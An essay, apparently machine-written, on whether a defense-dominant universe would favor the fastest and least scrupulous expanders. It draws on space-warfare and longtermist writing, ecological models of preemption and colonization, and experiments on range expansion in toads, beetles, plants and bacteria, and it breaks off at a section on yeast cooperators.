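# Expansion without aggression: whether a defense-dominant world favors the fastest and least scrupulous expanders

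## What defense dominance discourages and what it leaves open

Defense dominance means that holding a resource is much easier than taking it from its holder, so whoever gets there first can keep it. The idea comes from the study of international relations, and writers on the very long-term future have since applied it to space. Many of them find it reassuring, because a world in which attacks fail should see few attacks. But if nobody can profit by taking what others hold, they can gain only by claiming what nobody holds yet. Most of the world may then go to whoever spreads fastest, and perhaps to those who care least about anything besides spreading.

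*Offensive Dominance in Space* (Brian Goodman, 2024) expresses the balance between attack and defense as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3:1. If the ratio is k and the holding is worth V, an attacker who wants only profit stays away once k times the defender's spending exceeds V, so the defender can deter such an attacker by spending about V/k. At 3:1, that is still a third of the holding's value. At 100:1, it is one percent, which is closer to what people mean when they call a world defense-dominant.

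A coffee chain with a long lease on a city corner can keep that corner at little cost, and a rival has no practical way to push it out. Trying to do so anyway, or smashing the windows, would be aggression, which means taking or destroying what another agent already holds. Leasing an empty corner is expansion, which means growing by taking resources that no one yet holds. Suppose some chains put all their profit into new shops while others spend it on wages, and every new shop copies its chain's habits. After some years, the first kind of chain may run most of the shops in town, even though no shop has changed hands. This is selection, a change in the make-up of a population because some inherited traits lead to more copies or larger holdings than others.

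### The hopeful view

The older form of the hopeful view comes from astronomers who wanted to explain why no aliens have colonized Earth without concluding that aliens are rare. In *Galactic Civilizations*, William Newman and Carl Sagan (1978) pointed out that steady growth cannot last. A population growing at 2 percent a year would fill every habitable planet it could reach within about 500 years, even if it traveled at the speed of light. Any society that avoids ruin must therefore bring its growth close to zero. They also suggested that long life might select against colonists, because interstellar flight is dangerous and cautious near-immortals would outlive bold ones. They thought civilizations might also outgrow war in their first 100,000 years or so, before their territories are large enough to touch.

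Five years later Sagan and Newman turned this into an argument about survival, which the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quotes at length in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In their view, violent civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent apocalyptic weapons, so those that live long enough to colonize on a large scale are "precisely those least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism." Hanson also quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who expected the limits of growth to determine which civilizations survived, leaving a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations." Papagiannis (1988), in *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations*, reasoned that shipping resources between stars is unrealistic, so a civilization that is to last millions of years has to live on what its own system provides.

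This view doesn't depend on defense dominance, but defense dominance strengthens it. The view then no longer requires conquerors to destroy themselves. If they use more resources on each attack than they gain from it, they will fall behind neighbors who put the same resources to work at home. The survivors need not be especially ethical either. Rob Wiblin (2026), in a video for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes a universe that settles into a stable patchwork of galaxies, each belonging to whoever colonized it first. Even a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an agent that wants only to turn matter into paperclips, would not invade its neighbors in such a universe, because doing so would leave it with fewer paperclips.

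Wiblin takes the military side of this from *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025). Millidge imagines a war between two civilizations that each command a whole galaxy, with the galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Lasers are the attacker's most frightening weapon because they arrive without warning. With a galaxy's combined output of roughly 10^35 watts, a laser could deliver the energy needed to tear Earth apart, some 10^32 joules, in about a millisecond. But the attacker aims by light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. It will hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but miss a habitat that has changed course at random in the meantime.

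Projectiles at nine-tenths of the speed of light can steer toward a moving target, but a defender who spots the launch has more than a quarter of a million years to respond. Nudging the projectiles slightly off course is enough to make them miss, and takes far less energy than launching them did. Invasion ships have to brake, so they must carry fuel across the gap and point a bright exhaust at the enemy for thousands of years before facing an entrenched industrial civilization. A prudent defender would therefore scatter into billions of habitats on shifting orbits, despite some loss of efficiency.

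Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, assumes that both sides have reached the limits of technology and are about equally strong, and that the defender has prepared for the worst. A civilization still clustered around its stars could suffer devastating losses in the first strike. He gives the defense only a small advantage between neighboring stars.

Military writers often conclude that offense has the advantage in space near Earth. Goodman notes that in 2008 the United States destroyed a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars with an interceptor that cost $40 to $60 million in all. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that defenders in space lack concealment, fortified positions and nearby supplies. Others disagree. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls offense dominance in orbit a misperception, and Inkstick's *With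 Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* credits constellations of thousands of satellites with shifting the advantage toward defense. Millidge's case doesn't depend on who is right about orbit, because it rests on enormous distances, and Goodman himself lists distance among the things that help a defender. But the question remains open, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, expresses surprise at how many people tell him they are confident that space war favors the defense.

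### What remains to be taken

Sagan and Newman's phrase "aggressive galactic imperialism" covers both attacking other civilizations and settling empty worlds. Defense dominance discourages attacks but makes settlement more valuable, because whoever settles a world first can keep it. Millidge concludes that civilizations that start early should colonize early if they want a large share, since latecomers cannot take inhabited territory. Wiblin calls the settlement phase a "cosmic land grab" and expects a few million years of it to determine permanently who owns what.

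The philosopher William MacAskill develops the point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Defense had the advantage in the age of castles and again in the trenches of the First World War, and each time new weapons ended it. A civilization that had already invented everything possible would develop no new weapons. If star systems are strongly defense-dominant at that stage, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. Some owners might sell or give systems away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. MacAskill considers several ways to make that first allocation, including "finders keepers," an auction, and some principled procedure. Under finders keepers, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins could stay powerful permanently.

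That is a claim about a head start, and it would hold even if all the settlers were alike. The argument about fast expanders goes further, to what kind of agent ends up holding most of the world. It has five premises:

1. Agents can keep what they hold at low cost.
2. Much is still unowned, and it goes to the first taker.
3. Expanders differ in speed and pass the difference on to their offshoots.
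4. There is enough room and time for the difference to matter.
5. Other goals and scruples reduce speed. (A scruple is a value or constraint that makes an agent decline an action which would speed its expansion.)

Millidge's analysis supports the first premise best where expansion is already over. The secure defender he describes has had a long time to scatter its habitats and build sensors, while a new colony has a few fixed installations around a star, the sort of target he thinks an attacker could destroy with few resources. He also allows for short wars early in a galaxy's history, when two groups of colonizers arrive at about the same time. Holdings may therefore be hardest to defend at the frontier, where the argument depends most on their being safe. Distance also helps protect new colonies, though, since a rival strong enough to evict the colonizers may be far away.

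The rule that unowned things go to the first taker is an assumption about law as much as about physics. Hanson adopts it in his model of interstellar colonization because he finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce ownership of an empty star system against settlers traveling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If someone could enforce the results, an auction of the kind MacAskill mentions would favor the wealthiest bidders instead of the fastest settlers.

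The hopeful view is weakest on the third premise, that expanders differ and pass on their traits. Sagan and Newman saw that their conclusion required peaceful habits to hold "with very high precision" for every state and every individual in a civilization. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) finds the same weakness in many arguments that sustainability keeps civilizations small, and calls the assumption that everyone will behave alike the monocultural fallacy. The point about cautious immortals is also flawed in this way, because the cautious may well come to dominate the home planet while the bold leave and found the colonies.

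Billy Brown (2000), in the mailing-list post *RE: Kardeshev is pre-Spike thinking*, stated the objection bluntly. He wrote that replicators will take over even if 99.999999999 percent of the starting population choose not to replicate. At 2 percent growth a year, one replicator in a hundred billion would catch up with a static majority after 37 doublings, which takes less than 1,300 years. Brown believed this would happen from any starting conditions, but under defense dominance it would not happen if the non-replicators already occupied every place and could defend it, because the replicators would have nowhere to go. They can win only the part of the world that is still empty, so their eventual share depends on how large that part is.

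The amount of available space also limits how much an expander can gain by growing faster. Suppose two expanders begin with one star system each, and their holdings grow continuously at 2 percent and 2.1 percent a year. After t years the faster one is ahead by a factor of e^(0.001t), which is 2.7 after a thousand years and about 22,000 after ten thousand. If travel took no time, however, they would claim all of the galaxy's stars, which Newman and Sagan put at 250 billion, in roughly 1,240 years. The faster one would then hold between three and four times as much as the slower, which is a large advantage but far from a monopoly. Real travel times would make the process take far longer, and once the settled region was large, the speed of its edge would matter more than the growth rate inside it.

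Powerful technology could even remove the contest. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. If one launch could claim everything within reach, there would be no succession of colonies for selection to act on, and the result would depend on who controlled the launch.

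### Fast, acquisitive and unscrupulous

Discussions of this subject often treat three traits as one. An agent is fast if its holdings or its frontier expand quickly, for whatever reason. It is acquisitive if it wants more holdings and does not stop at a comfortable level. It is unscrupulous if it lacks the values and constraints that would make it reject a quicker method.

An expander can be fast or acquisitive without being unscrupulous, and unscrupulous without being either. A coffee chain that treats its staff well may open shops faster than a mean and badly run competitor. An owner who cheats the staff may be content with a single shop. A charity might want a shop on every corner in town to fund a hospital, which would make it both acquisitive and scrupulous. Carlsmith describes a cosmic version of this last case, in which a utilitarian, who wants resources to create as much welfare as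 possible, can act just like a paperclip maximizer until it is time to use the resources.

The first four premises favor only speed and some acquisitiveness, since an agent that is satisfied stops expanding and leaves the remaining room to others. Only the fifth premise favors a lack of scruple. Carlsmith gives reasons to take that premise seriously. A refusal to lie or steal may be a handicap against rivals who do both. Any wish to save resources for later may also be a handicap against a "locust," an agent that values only growing and spreading as fast as possible.

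How far a scruple sets an expander back depends on whether it slows growth once or all the time. In the example of the two expanders, a constraint that lowered growth from 2.1 to 2 percent would leave its holder with less than a third of what the rival had by the time the galaxy was full. If both instead grew at 2 percent, but one spent ten years deliberating before it set out, it would trail the other by about 18 percent, and that proportion would stay the same while both still had room to grow.

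## Selection when occupied places cannot be taken

Population biologists study how small inherited differences in growth add up, and many of the organisms they study live under something close to defense dominance. An acorn cannot displace a grown oak. It has to land in a gap, and once it has grown there, later acorns cannot displace it either. Biologists use the term preemption for cases like this, where newcomers can settle only in empty places. Their models offer a test of premises 3 and 4, that expanders pass on differences in speed and that there is enough room and time for those differences to matter.

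### Fast growth on empty ground

The usual starting point is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K),

where N is the size of a population, r is its growth rate when room is plentiful, and K is the carrying capacity, the size at which growth stops. A population at one percent of K grows at almost the full rate r. At half of K it grows at half that rate, and at K it does not grow at all.

In 1967 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson used these two parameters to name two kinds of selection. Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002), in *r- and K-selection revisited*, trace the idea to a scenario in which animals or plants have just reached an island. Resources are plentiful at first, and the lineages that spread fastest are those that quickly gather resources and turn them into offspring, which is r-selection. Once the island fills up, the advantage passes to lineages that use scarce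 resources efficiently, which is K-selection. The same thing can happen on a mainland when a storm or a hard winter cuts a population back and leaves room for it to regrow.

In these terms, the settlement of unowned territory is a long period of r-selection. MacArthur and Wilson spent only a paragraph predicting what the winners would be like. Eric Pianka went much further in 1970, with a table he had originally drawn up for an elementary class at the University of Texas. It listed rapid development, early reproduction, small bodies, a single burst of breeding and short lives for r-selected species, and the opposite traits for K-selected species. Pianka summed up the two columns as "productivity" and "efficiency." In his table, as in the fifth premise of the argument about expanders, a high growth rate comes with a whole set of other traits.

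Biologists spent a decade sorting species into the table's columns. A 1976 study of two American lizards shows how this went wrong. Derickson labeled one species r-selected because it matured earlier and laid more clutches, and predicted that it would have more food, store more fat and use its food less efficiently. Most of the predictions held. But nobody had measured whether either population was crowded, how much its numbers fluctuated or what was killing the lizards, so the results could not show that empty room had caused the difference. Stephen Stearns attacked such work in 1976 and 1977 for its lack of rigor, and in 1992 he called the r/K explanation "suggestive and influential but incorrect." Henry Wilbur and colleagues had already complained in 1974 that the r/K explanation attributed the evolution of whole lives to a single cause, when predators and changeable weather must matter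 too.

Experiments supported only part of the theory. Laurence Mueller and colleagues kept some lines of fruit flies at low density and others at high density for many generations. The low-density lines evolved faster growth when uncrowded and slower growth when crowded, while the high-density lines evolved larvae that fed faster and competed better. MacArthur and Wilson would have predicted both results, but the flies did not evolve Pianka's packages of traits. Pitcher-plant mosquitoes from crowded and uncrowded natural populations likewise differed in competitive ability but not in the timing of their life cycles.

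Biologists now explain the timing of breeding mostly by how mortality varies with age. Selection favors breeding early and heavily when adults face more danger, and waiting when the young do. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* (2018) notes that Pianka's r-traits, such as early and heavy breeding, can arise even in stable, full populations when mortality is high. It also points out that no population can grow exponentially for long, so lasting r-selection needs repeated crashes that make room again.

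Reznick's guppies, from mountain streams in Trinidad, show that a high growth rate can be misleading. Guppies that live among large predators breed early and often, while those above the waterfalls, where there are no large predators, breed later and less. Reznick and colleagues used field data to simulate moving fish between the two habitats. The fast breeders had the higher growth rate in both. In the simulated move upstream, all nine of their populations grew from 150 fish to more than 1,000 within a year. But when researchers moved real fast breeders into empty streams above the falls, their descendants evolved to breed later and less. The simulations probably failed to predict this because they left out crowding. A later analysis that included crowding found that the two types were equally fit, each in its own streams.

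The part of the theory that has held up is the claim that success depends on how full a place is. Baldini (2015), in *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, makes the general point that what selection maximizes depends on whether and how something limits population growth. For expanders, this means that r is the right measure only while there is plenty of room, and that we can infer little about an expander's other traits from a high r alone.

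### Which settler keeps the ground

To see what happens once room runs short, biologists use a model that counts places instead of individuals. Suppose several types of settler share a large number of places, each of which is either empty or held by one of them. Under preemption, the share p_i of type i changes according to

dp_i/dt = c_i p_i (1 − Σp) − m_i p_i.

Here Σp is the sum of all the types' shares, so the bracket is the fraction of places still empty. Each holding sends out founders at the colonizing rate c_i. A founder succeeds if it lands on an empty place and fails otherwise. The type loses holdings at rate m_i for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as old age, accident or, for a coffee shop, bankruptcy. The version with one type goes back to the ecologist Richard Levins. Aguirre, Capitán and Alonso (2026), in *Coexistence coalitions in propagule disperser quasi-communities*, point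 out that it is also the logistic equation with deaths added.

Type i grows when the empty fraction is above m_i/c_i and shrinks when it is below. On its own, it fills places until the empty fraction falls to m_i/c_i. The type with the highest ratio of c to m can therefore keep growing at an empty fraction so low that every other type shrinks, and it eventually excludes the rest. Aguirre and colleagues note that under strict preemption, species can coexist only if their rates balance exactly.

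For example, a strong competitor with c = 0.2 and a fast colonizer with c = 0.25 each lose a tenth of their holdings a year, so m = 0.1. Alone, the strong competitor leaves half the places empty. If a few fast colonizers then arrive, they grow at 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 2.5 percent a year. Once they have taken over, only 40 percent of places are empty, and the strong competitor declines by 2 percent a year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.02). It dies out even though nobody has taken a place from it, because preemption prevents it from using its strength to take occupied places.

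The result reverses if the strong can evict the weak. In a well-known model that the ecologist David Tilman published in 1994, the types form a strict ranking. Each can settle on empty places and on places that a weaker type holds, and it loses places to every stronger type. Miller, Clenet and colleagues (2024), in *Coexistence of many species under a random competition–colonization trade-off*, write the model as

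dp_i/dt = c_i p_i (1 − Σ_{j≤i} p_j) − m p_i − Σ_{j<i} c_j p_j p_i,

with the strongest type numbered 1. The strong competitor now ignores the fast colonizer completely and settles at half the places. The fast colonizer, when rare, founds new holdings at a rate of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 but loses them at 0.1 to ordinary causes and another 0.1 to eviction, so it shrinks by 7.5 percent a year. The Supporting Information to the same paper gives the condition for its survival as c_2 > c_1²/m. Here that is 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4, so the weaker type would have to colonize twice as fast as the stronger one merely to survive. If places became twice as durable for everyone, with m = 0.05, it would need a rate above 0.8.

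| | Preemption | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fast colonizer arrives when strong competitor is established | grows 2.5% a year | shrinks 7.5% a year |
| Places held in the end | fast colonizer 60%, strong competitor 0% | strong competitor 50%, fast colonizer 0% |

Fast colonizers can survive even when stronger species can evict them. When Miller and colleagues drew species at random from pools of two to more than a thousand, about half typically survived under Tilman's displacement model, with weak but rapid colonizers living in places that stronger species had not yet reached. Under strict preemption, only one species would survive from a uniform pool of any size. The displacement model is hard to test against nature, however. Hastings, McCann and Gellner (2025), in *Competition–colonization trade-off can explain any observed abundances and assumed competitive hierarchies*, proved that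 suitable colonization rates can make it fit any set of abundances, with the species ranked in any competitive order, so abundances alone do not show which species can evict which.

Aggression can even select against speed. Calcagno, Jarne and colleagues (2017), in *Diversity spurs diversification in ecological communities*, simulated takeovers in a species that had to trade colonizing ability against competitive ability. Starting alone, the species evolved a low colonizing rate, because a mutant that could evict its relatives gained more than one that reached empty places sooner. Defense dominance removes that check on speed, so in the peaceful world of the hopeful view, slower settlers lose one means of containing faster ones.

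### Defenses that sometimes fail

Real defenses are rarely perfect. In *Coexistence in a metacommunity*, Calcagno, Mouquet and colleagues (2006) studied the range between Tilman's model and strict preemption by letting takeovers succeed only some of the time. They found that partial preemption can make coexistence more likely, provided that the species are not too limited in their ability to colonize and that a slightly stronger species doesn't always beat a slightly weaker one. Frederick Adler's *Commentary on Calcagno et al. (2006)* explains that preemption protects weak but fast colonizers, so they need less of a speed advantage to survive. It also sets a minimum speed for strong species, which can no longer survive by takeovers alone. In Adler's example, two species drawn at random could coexist 28 percent of the time when the takeover factor was 0.1, against 11.5 percent when it was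 1, although he warns that the result depends on how the species are drawn.

In the worked example, the fast colonizer excludes the strong competitor only if at least five in six attacks on its places fail. Suppose the strong competitor's founders take a place from the fast colonizer with probability g, and the fast colonizer never takes one back. The strong competitor can return to a world full of fast colonizers if 0.2 × 0.4 + g × 0.2 × 0.6 exceeds 0.1, which means g must be above one in six. The fast colonizer can enter a world full of strong competitors if 0.25 × 0.5 exceeds 0.1 + g × 0.2 × 0.5, which means g must be below one in four. Between those limits the two coexist, and when g is one in five, each ends up with about 28 percent of the places.

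These thresholds apply to one pair of rates. In the model, a seed that lands on an occupied place takes no more of its parent's resources than any other seed, whereas an invasion fleet takes a lot of resources, so a world in which a fifth of attacks would succeed may still see very few of them. Still, strict preemption is the limiting case, and a defense that fails moderately often is enough for the slower type to survive.

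Two other features of real places also weaken the result. The first is that founders may arrive together. Yu and Wilson (2001), in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead*, considered trees, whose seeds cannot displace adults but compete for the gap when an adult dies. They found that a trade-off between competing and colonizing cannot by itself keep both types alive, but can if the density of suitable places varies between regions. Kisdi and Geritz (2003), in *Competition–colonization trade-off between perennial plants*, let a random number of juveniles reach each vacant site and gave one species' juveniles the advantage there. The two species could then coexist, even though juveniles still could not displace established adults. Strength can thus matter under preemption if rivals reach an empty place at nearly the same time, as in the short early wars between colonizers that Millidge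 allows for.

Places may also differ in type. Aguirre and colleagues review a model with strict preemption in which several species coexist over a broad range of conditions because each does better in some habitats than in others. They also review an older model in which the number of species cannot exceed the number of habitat types. The settler that is fastest on average may therefore not be fastest everywhere. It takes the whole territory only if it has the highest c/m in every type of place, or if founders from its best places keep outnumbering rival founders in the other places.

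### Durability counts as much as speed

Because the final contest depends on the ratio c/m, a settler that makes its holdings last twice as long gains as much as one that founds new holdings twice as fast. Early on, when nearly everything is empty, a type's growth rate r is c − m, and a high c usually matters more than a low m.

Two coffee chains competing for corners in a town illustrate how a slower expander can overtake a faster one. When corners are free, the first chain opens 0.25 new shops per existing shop per year, and its shops last ten years on average, so c/m is 2.5. The second opens only 0.15, but its shops last twenty years, so c/m is 3. While nearly all corners are vacant, the first chain grows at 15 percent a year and the second at 10. If they start level and corners stay plentiful for 30 years, the first will have four and a half times as many shops. But when the first chain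 reaches its limit, 40 percent of the corners are still vacant at any time, and the second chain can still grow by 1 percent a year. Eventually the second chain holds two thirds of the corners and the first holds none. If the second chain's shops last longer because it treats its staff better, the more scrupulous chain wins despite its slower early growth.

Bacteria provide some evidence of a trade-off between speed and durability. Ontiveros, Capitán and colleagues (2023), in *Colonization–persistence trade-offs in natural bacterial communities*, followed bacteria in Pyrenean lakes, Swiss soils and shallow salt lakes in a Spanish desert for one to four years. They recorded which kinds appeared and disappeared between samples, and from this estimated how quickly each colonized and how long it stayed. In all three settings, faster colonizers persisted for less time. A group that colonized twice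 as fast lasted about half as long (a slope close to −1 on logarithmic scales).

A trade-off this tight makes c/m nearly equal for all types, so selection has little effect even though they differ widely in speed. The study does not test exclusion, because its model treats species as independent, and bacteria in a lake may be a poor guide to chains or civilizations. But it shows that premise 3 needs more than inherited differences in speed. It also requires that faster expansion not make holdings fail sooner, a condition that expanders who cut corners to grow could easily fail to meet.

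### When nothing is ever lost

Even with a clear advantage in c/m, a newcomer under preemption has to wait for vacancies. If two types lose holdings at the same rate m, a rare fast type in a world full of slow ones grows at a rate of m(c_fast/c_slow − 1). A 25 percent advantage in c therefore gives a growth rate of m/4. The fast type doubles every 28 years if holdings last ten years on average, and every 2.8 million years if they last a million, however quickly either type can build a colony. Takeover is even slower if founders can only reach places next to their own. *Spatial competition and the dynamics of rarity in a temporally varying environment* (2011) models preemption on a grid where each occupant spreads only to its four neighboring sites, and finds that weaker residents can persist for long periods before being excluded.

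When m is zero, nobody ever loses a place, so no vacancies appear once space is full and the c/m rule no longer applies. Selection happens only while the territory is filling, and the shares the types hold when it is full are permanent. This case is the closest to the stable patchwork of galaxies that Wiblin describes.

Calculating the final shares takes only a few lines. Let types A and B grow logistically into the same space, so that

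dN_A/dt = r_A N_A (1 − N/K) and dN_B/dt = r_B N_B (1 − N/K),

where N is their combined total. Crowding slows both by the same factor. Dividing one equation by the other removes that factor, and integrating what remains gives

N_B/N_B0 = (N_A/N_A0)^(r_B/r_A),

where N_A0 and N_B0 are the starting amounts. If A has grown a millionfold and B's growth rate is twice A's, B has grown by a million squared. The exact shape of the slowdown makes no difference as long as it affects both types equally.

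Suppose B starts with 1 percent of the total and there is room for a ten-billionfold expansion. B finishes with about 47 percent if its growth rate is 20 percent higher, but only about 1.3 percent if its growth rate is 1 percent higher. The table gives B's final share for these and other cases.

| B's growth advantage | Room for 100-fold expansion | Room for million-fold | Room for ten-billion-fold |
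|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 13.5% | 47% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 81% | 99% |

These figures are much less dramatic than Brown's prediction because the majority in his scenario did not grow at all, which makes the ratio of growth rates infinite. If the majority expands only slightly more slowly than the minority, it takes most of the room before the minority can overtake it.

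Time does not appear in the formula. If both types grew a thousand times faster, they would fill the space sooner but end with the same shares. The fourth premise is therefore about room, specifically how many doublings it allows. A ten-billionfold expansion is only 33 doublings, and a 20 percent advantage multiplies B's size relative to A's by about 1.15 each time A doubles. Selection among ordinary organisms can work with far smaller advantages because births and deaths continue for thousands of generations after the habitat is full. The reachable universe is also limited, but if nobody ever vacates the space they occupy, selection stops once it is full.

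Starting share also matters a great deal. If B begins with half the total instead of 1 percent, its 20 percent advantage leaves it with 98 percent. Anyone arguing that fast expanders will dominate therefore has to account for how common they are when expansion begins, as well as how much faster they are.

The third premise must also hold for the whole expansion. Suppose B keeps its 20 percent advantage only until A has grown a thousandfold. After that, B's offshoots lose whatever made their founders fast, and they grow at A's rate. B then ends with about 4 percent instead of 47. A culture that prizes growth might easily drift that far over 33 doublings, and a rival that sees it pulling ahead might copy its methods. But an expander that could pass on its aims and methods without error would keep its full advantage throughout.

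Disasters can restart selection for fast growth. If one emptied 99 percent of all places at random after the ten-billionfold expansion, the survivors could grow another hundredfold, and B's share would rise from 47 percent to about 67. Each further round of disaster and regrowth would raise it again. So even when holdings are safe from rivals, recurring catastrophes keep favoring fast growth, which would otherwise be an advantage only during the first expansion.

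In all of these calculations, every settler can reach the remaining empty places equally easily. But in a territory that fills from the edge outward, settlers at the frontier can reach nearly all of the empty places, while settlers deep in the interior can reach none.

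## What evolves at the edge of an expanding population

In 1935 people released cane toads in northeastern Queensland, Australia, to control insect pests. The toads did little to control the pests but spread across the tropical north, at 15 kilometers a year or less in the first decades and later at 55 to 60. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* cites radio-tracking studies in which toads in long-settled areas moved less than 10 meters a night on average, while toads at the frontier moved more than 200. Offspring bred in the laboratory inherit the difference. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* reports that cane toads are fairly sedentary in their native range and in Hawaii, so the frontier toads must have become more mobile, rather than the toads in long-settled areas becoming less so.

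The main explanation is a process biologists call spatial sorting. In each generation, the toads that travel farthest end up at the front, where the only available mates are other toads that have traveled far. Their offspring tend to inherit long-distance habits from both parents, and they start from the front. *Tumor Evolution in Space* credits Shine and colleagues with showing that spatial sorting can separate fast movers from slow ones even if the fast ones have no advantage in survival or reproduction.

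Fast movers usually have a reproductive advantage because they find uncrowded ground. On an island, r-selection, which favors rapid reproduction, fades as the land fills up, but a moving frontier offers empty ground to every generation. Quanta Magazine's *On the Microbial Frontier, Cooperation Thrives* (2013) reports that in French Canada, women on the frontier of settlement had 15 percent more children than other women. They tended to marry a year earlier, perhaps because young farmers could get good land more easily. Living at the frontier may have been enough to cause these differences, without any inherited difference between the women.

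### How fast a frontier moves

The usual model of a moving frontier goes back to the geneticist R. A. Fisher in 1937. It adds random movement to the logistic equation:

∂u/∂t = ru(1 − u/K) + D ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the population density at position x, and D measures dispersal, or how readily individuals wander. The population forms a wave that advances into empty ground at a constant speed,

v = 2√(rD).

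The frontier's speed does not depend on the carrying capacity K. It is proportional to the square root of rD, so a 20 percent rise in either r or D increases the speed by only about 9.5 percent.

Small differences in speed can determine who gets the frontier. Deforet, Carmona-Fontaine and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution at the edge of expanding populations*, studied a mutant bacterium with extra flagella, the tails that bacteria swim with. It disperses about twice as fast as the ordinary strain but grows about 10 percent more slowly. In well-mixed liquid, where moving around doesn't help, the mutant loses. On soft gel, its frontier should advance about 34 percent faster, because frontier speed is proportional to the square root of dispersal rate times growth rate (√(2 × 0.9) ≈ 1.34). The mutant took over the edge there despite starting outnumbered ten to one. When the researchers instead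 put ordinary bacteria into an expanding colony of mutants, the mutants soon left them behind.

Deforet and colleagues showed that a newcomer's share of the edge initially grows at the rate

(v_2² − v_1²)/(4D_2),

where v_1 and v_2 are the speeds at which the resident and the newcomer would each advance alone. The newcomer therefore takes over only if its own frontier would be faster. It can afford to grow slowly or disperse slowly, but the other trait has to make up for it.

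Slower growers therefore lose more at a frontier than in a territory where everyone can reach every empty place. In such a territory, a type that started at 1 percent and grew 20 percent faster than its rival ended with less than half the total, even after a ten-billionfold expansion. If the same type starts with 1 percent of the edge of a frontier and disperses no better than its rival, the formula above implies that it draws level there once the frontier has advanced roughly 46 times √(D/r), a measure of the frontier's width. It then takes nearly all the territory beyond that point, however much there is.

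Slower but more durable settlers may still take over behind the frontier. If the two coffee chains described earlier are equally good at reaching new towns, the fast chain's frontier moves about 22 percent faster, so it gets to each town first. The durable chain moves in as the fast chain's shops close. But it grows there by only 1 percent a year, compared with 15 percent for the fast chain at the frontier, so this second wave travels at most about a quarter as fast as the first.

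### Experiments with shuffled settlers

The toad invasion happened only once, so it can't show how much of the acceleration was due to evolution. *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne, 2017) describes 60 small invasions in which flour beetles spread along rows of flour-filled boxes connected by two-millimeter holes. In some rows, the beetles bred wherever they had walked to. In the others, the researchers shuffled the beetles between boxes every generation, keeping the number in each box the same, so that good walkers couldn't gather at the front.

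Over eight generations, the unshuffled populations spread 6 percent faster than the shuffled ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 11.6). When uncrowded, descendants of their frontier beetles dispersed 92 percent more than those of their interior beetles. However, their growth rate was 9.9 percent lower than that of the shuffled beetles. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues applied Fisher's formula to these traits and estimated a maximum gain in speed of 13 percent, which is consistent with the 6 percent they observed.

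Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, ran a similar experiment with 18 populations of bean beetles, nine of them shuffled, in chains of petri dishes that each held seven black-eyed peas. After ten generations, the unshuffled populations had spread 8.9 percent farther than the shuffled ones. The variance in speed among the unshuffled populations was also 41 times as high, and they included the two slowest populations in the experiment.

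Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, compared evolving populations of thale cress with populations that they kept resetting to the original genetic make-up. After six generations, the evolving plants had spread 11 percent farther than the reset ones over continuous habitat, but 200 percent farther in the most fragmented landscapes. A likely reason is that only the best dispersers can cross a wide gap, so a modest improvement can determine whether a population crosses at all. If so, differences in spreading ability may matter more among islands or stars than on open ground.

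All three experiments support the third premise, that expanders differ in speed and pass the difference on. The gains on continuous ground were modest, but they came within ten generations, while the toads have had more than 80 years to evolve. The beetles' gains probably came from re-sorting existing genetic variation rather than from new mutations.

### What the fastest spreaders give up

Burton, Phillips and Travis (2010), in *Trade-offs and the evolution of life-histories during range expansion*, modeled organisms with a trade-off among dispersal, reproduction and competitive ability. They predicted that frontier populations become better at spreading and weaker as competitors, because a settler at the edge has few rivals nearby and little use for the ability to compete in a crowd.

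Experiments support the gain in dispersal much more strongly than the loss of competitive ability. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues tested whether frontier beetles did better in uncrowded conditions and worse in crowded ones, but found that they grew more slowly at every density. The bean beetles' reproductive rate did not change. Williams and colleagues interpreted their results as consistent with evolution in both dispersal and competitive ability, so the trade-off may exist in some species.

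More commonly, faster dispersers reproduce less. Deforet and colleagues list many examples, including the cane toads, whose frontier populations have lower birth rates, and invasive pines in South Africa, whose lighter seeds travel farther but produce weaker seedlings. A settler can be fast at the frontier despite a lower growth rate, as the mutant bacterium was.

Fast spreaders do not have to overexploit their resources either. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, found that expansion in laboratory microcosms led to greater dispersal, as expected. But population densities were higher near the edge than in the interior, the reverse of what theory had suggested. They proposed that the better dispersers foraged more prudently and so left more food in the areas they occupied. The experiments therefore give little support to the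 idea that selection for fast spread also produces organisms that overexploit their resources.

### Cooperators at the frontier

In two experiments with yeast, cooperators beat defectors in a race for empty ground, even though defectors save the resources that helping others takes. Cooperators release an enzyme that breaks table sugar down into simpler sugars, which any nearby cell can eat. Defectors eat these sugars without making the enzyme.

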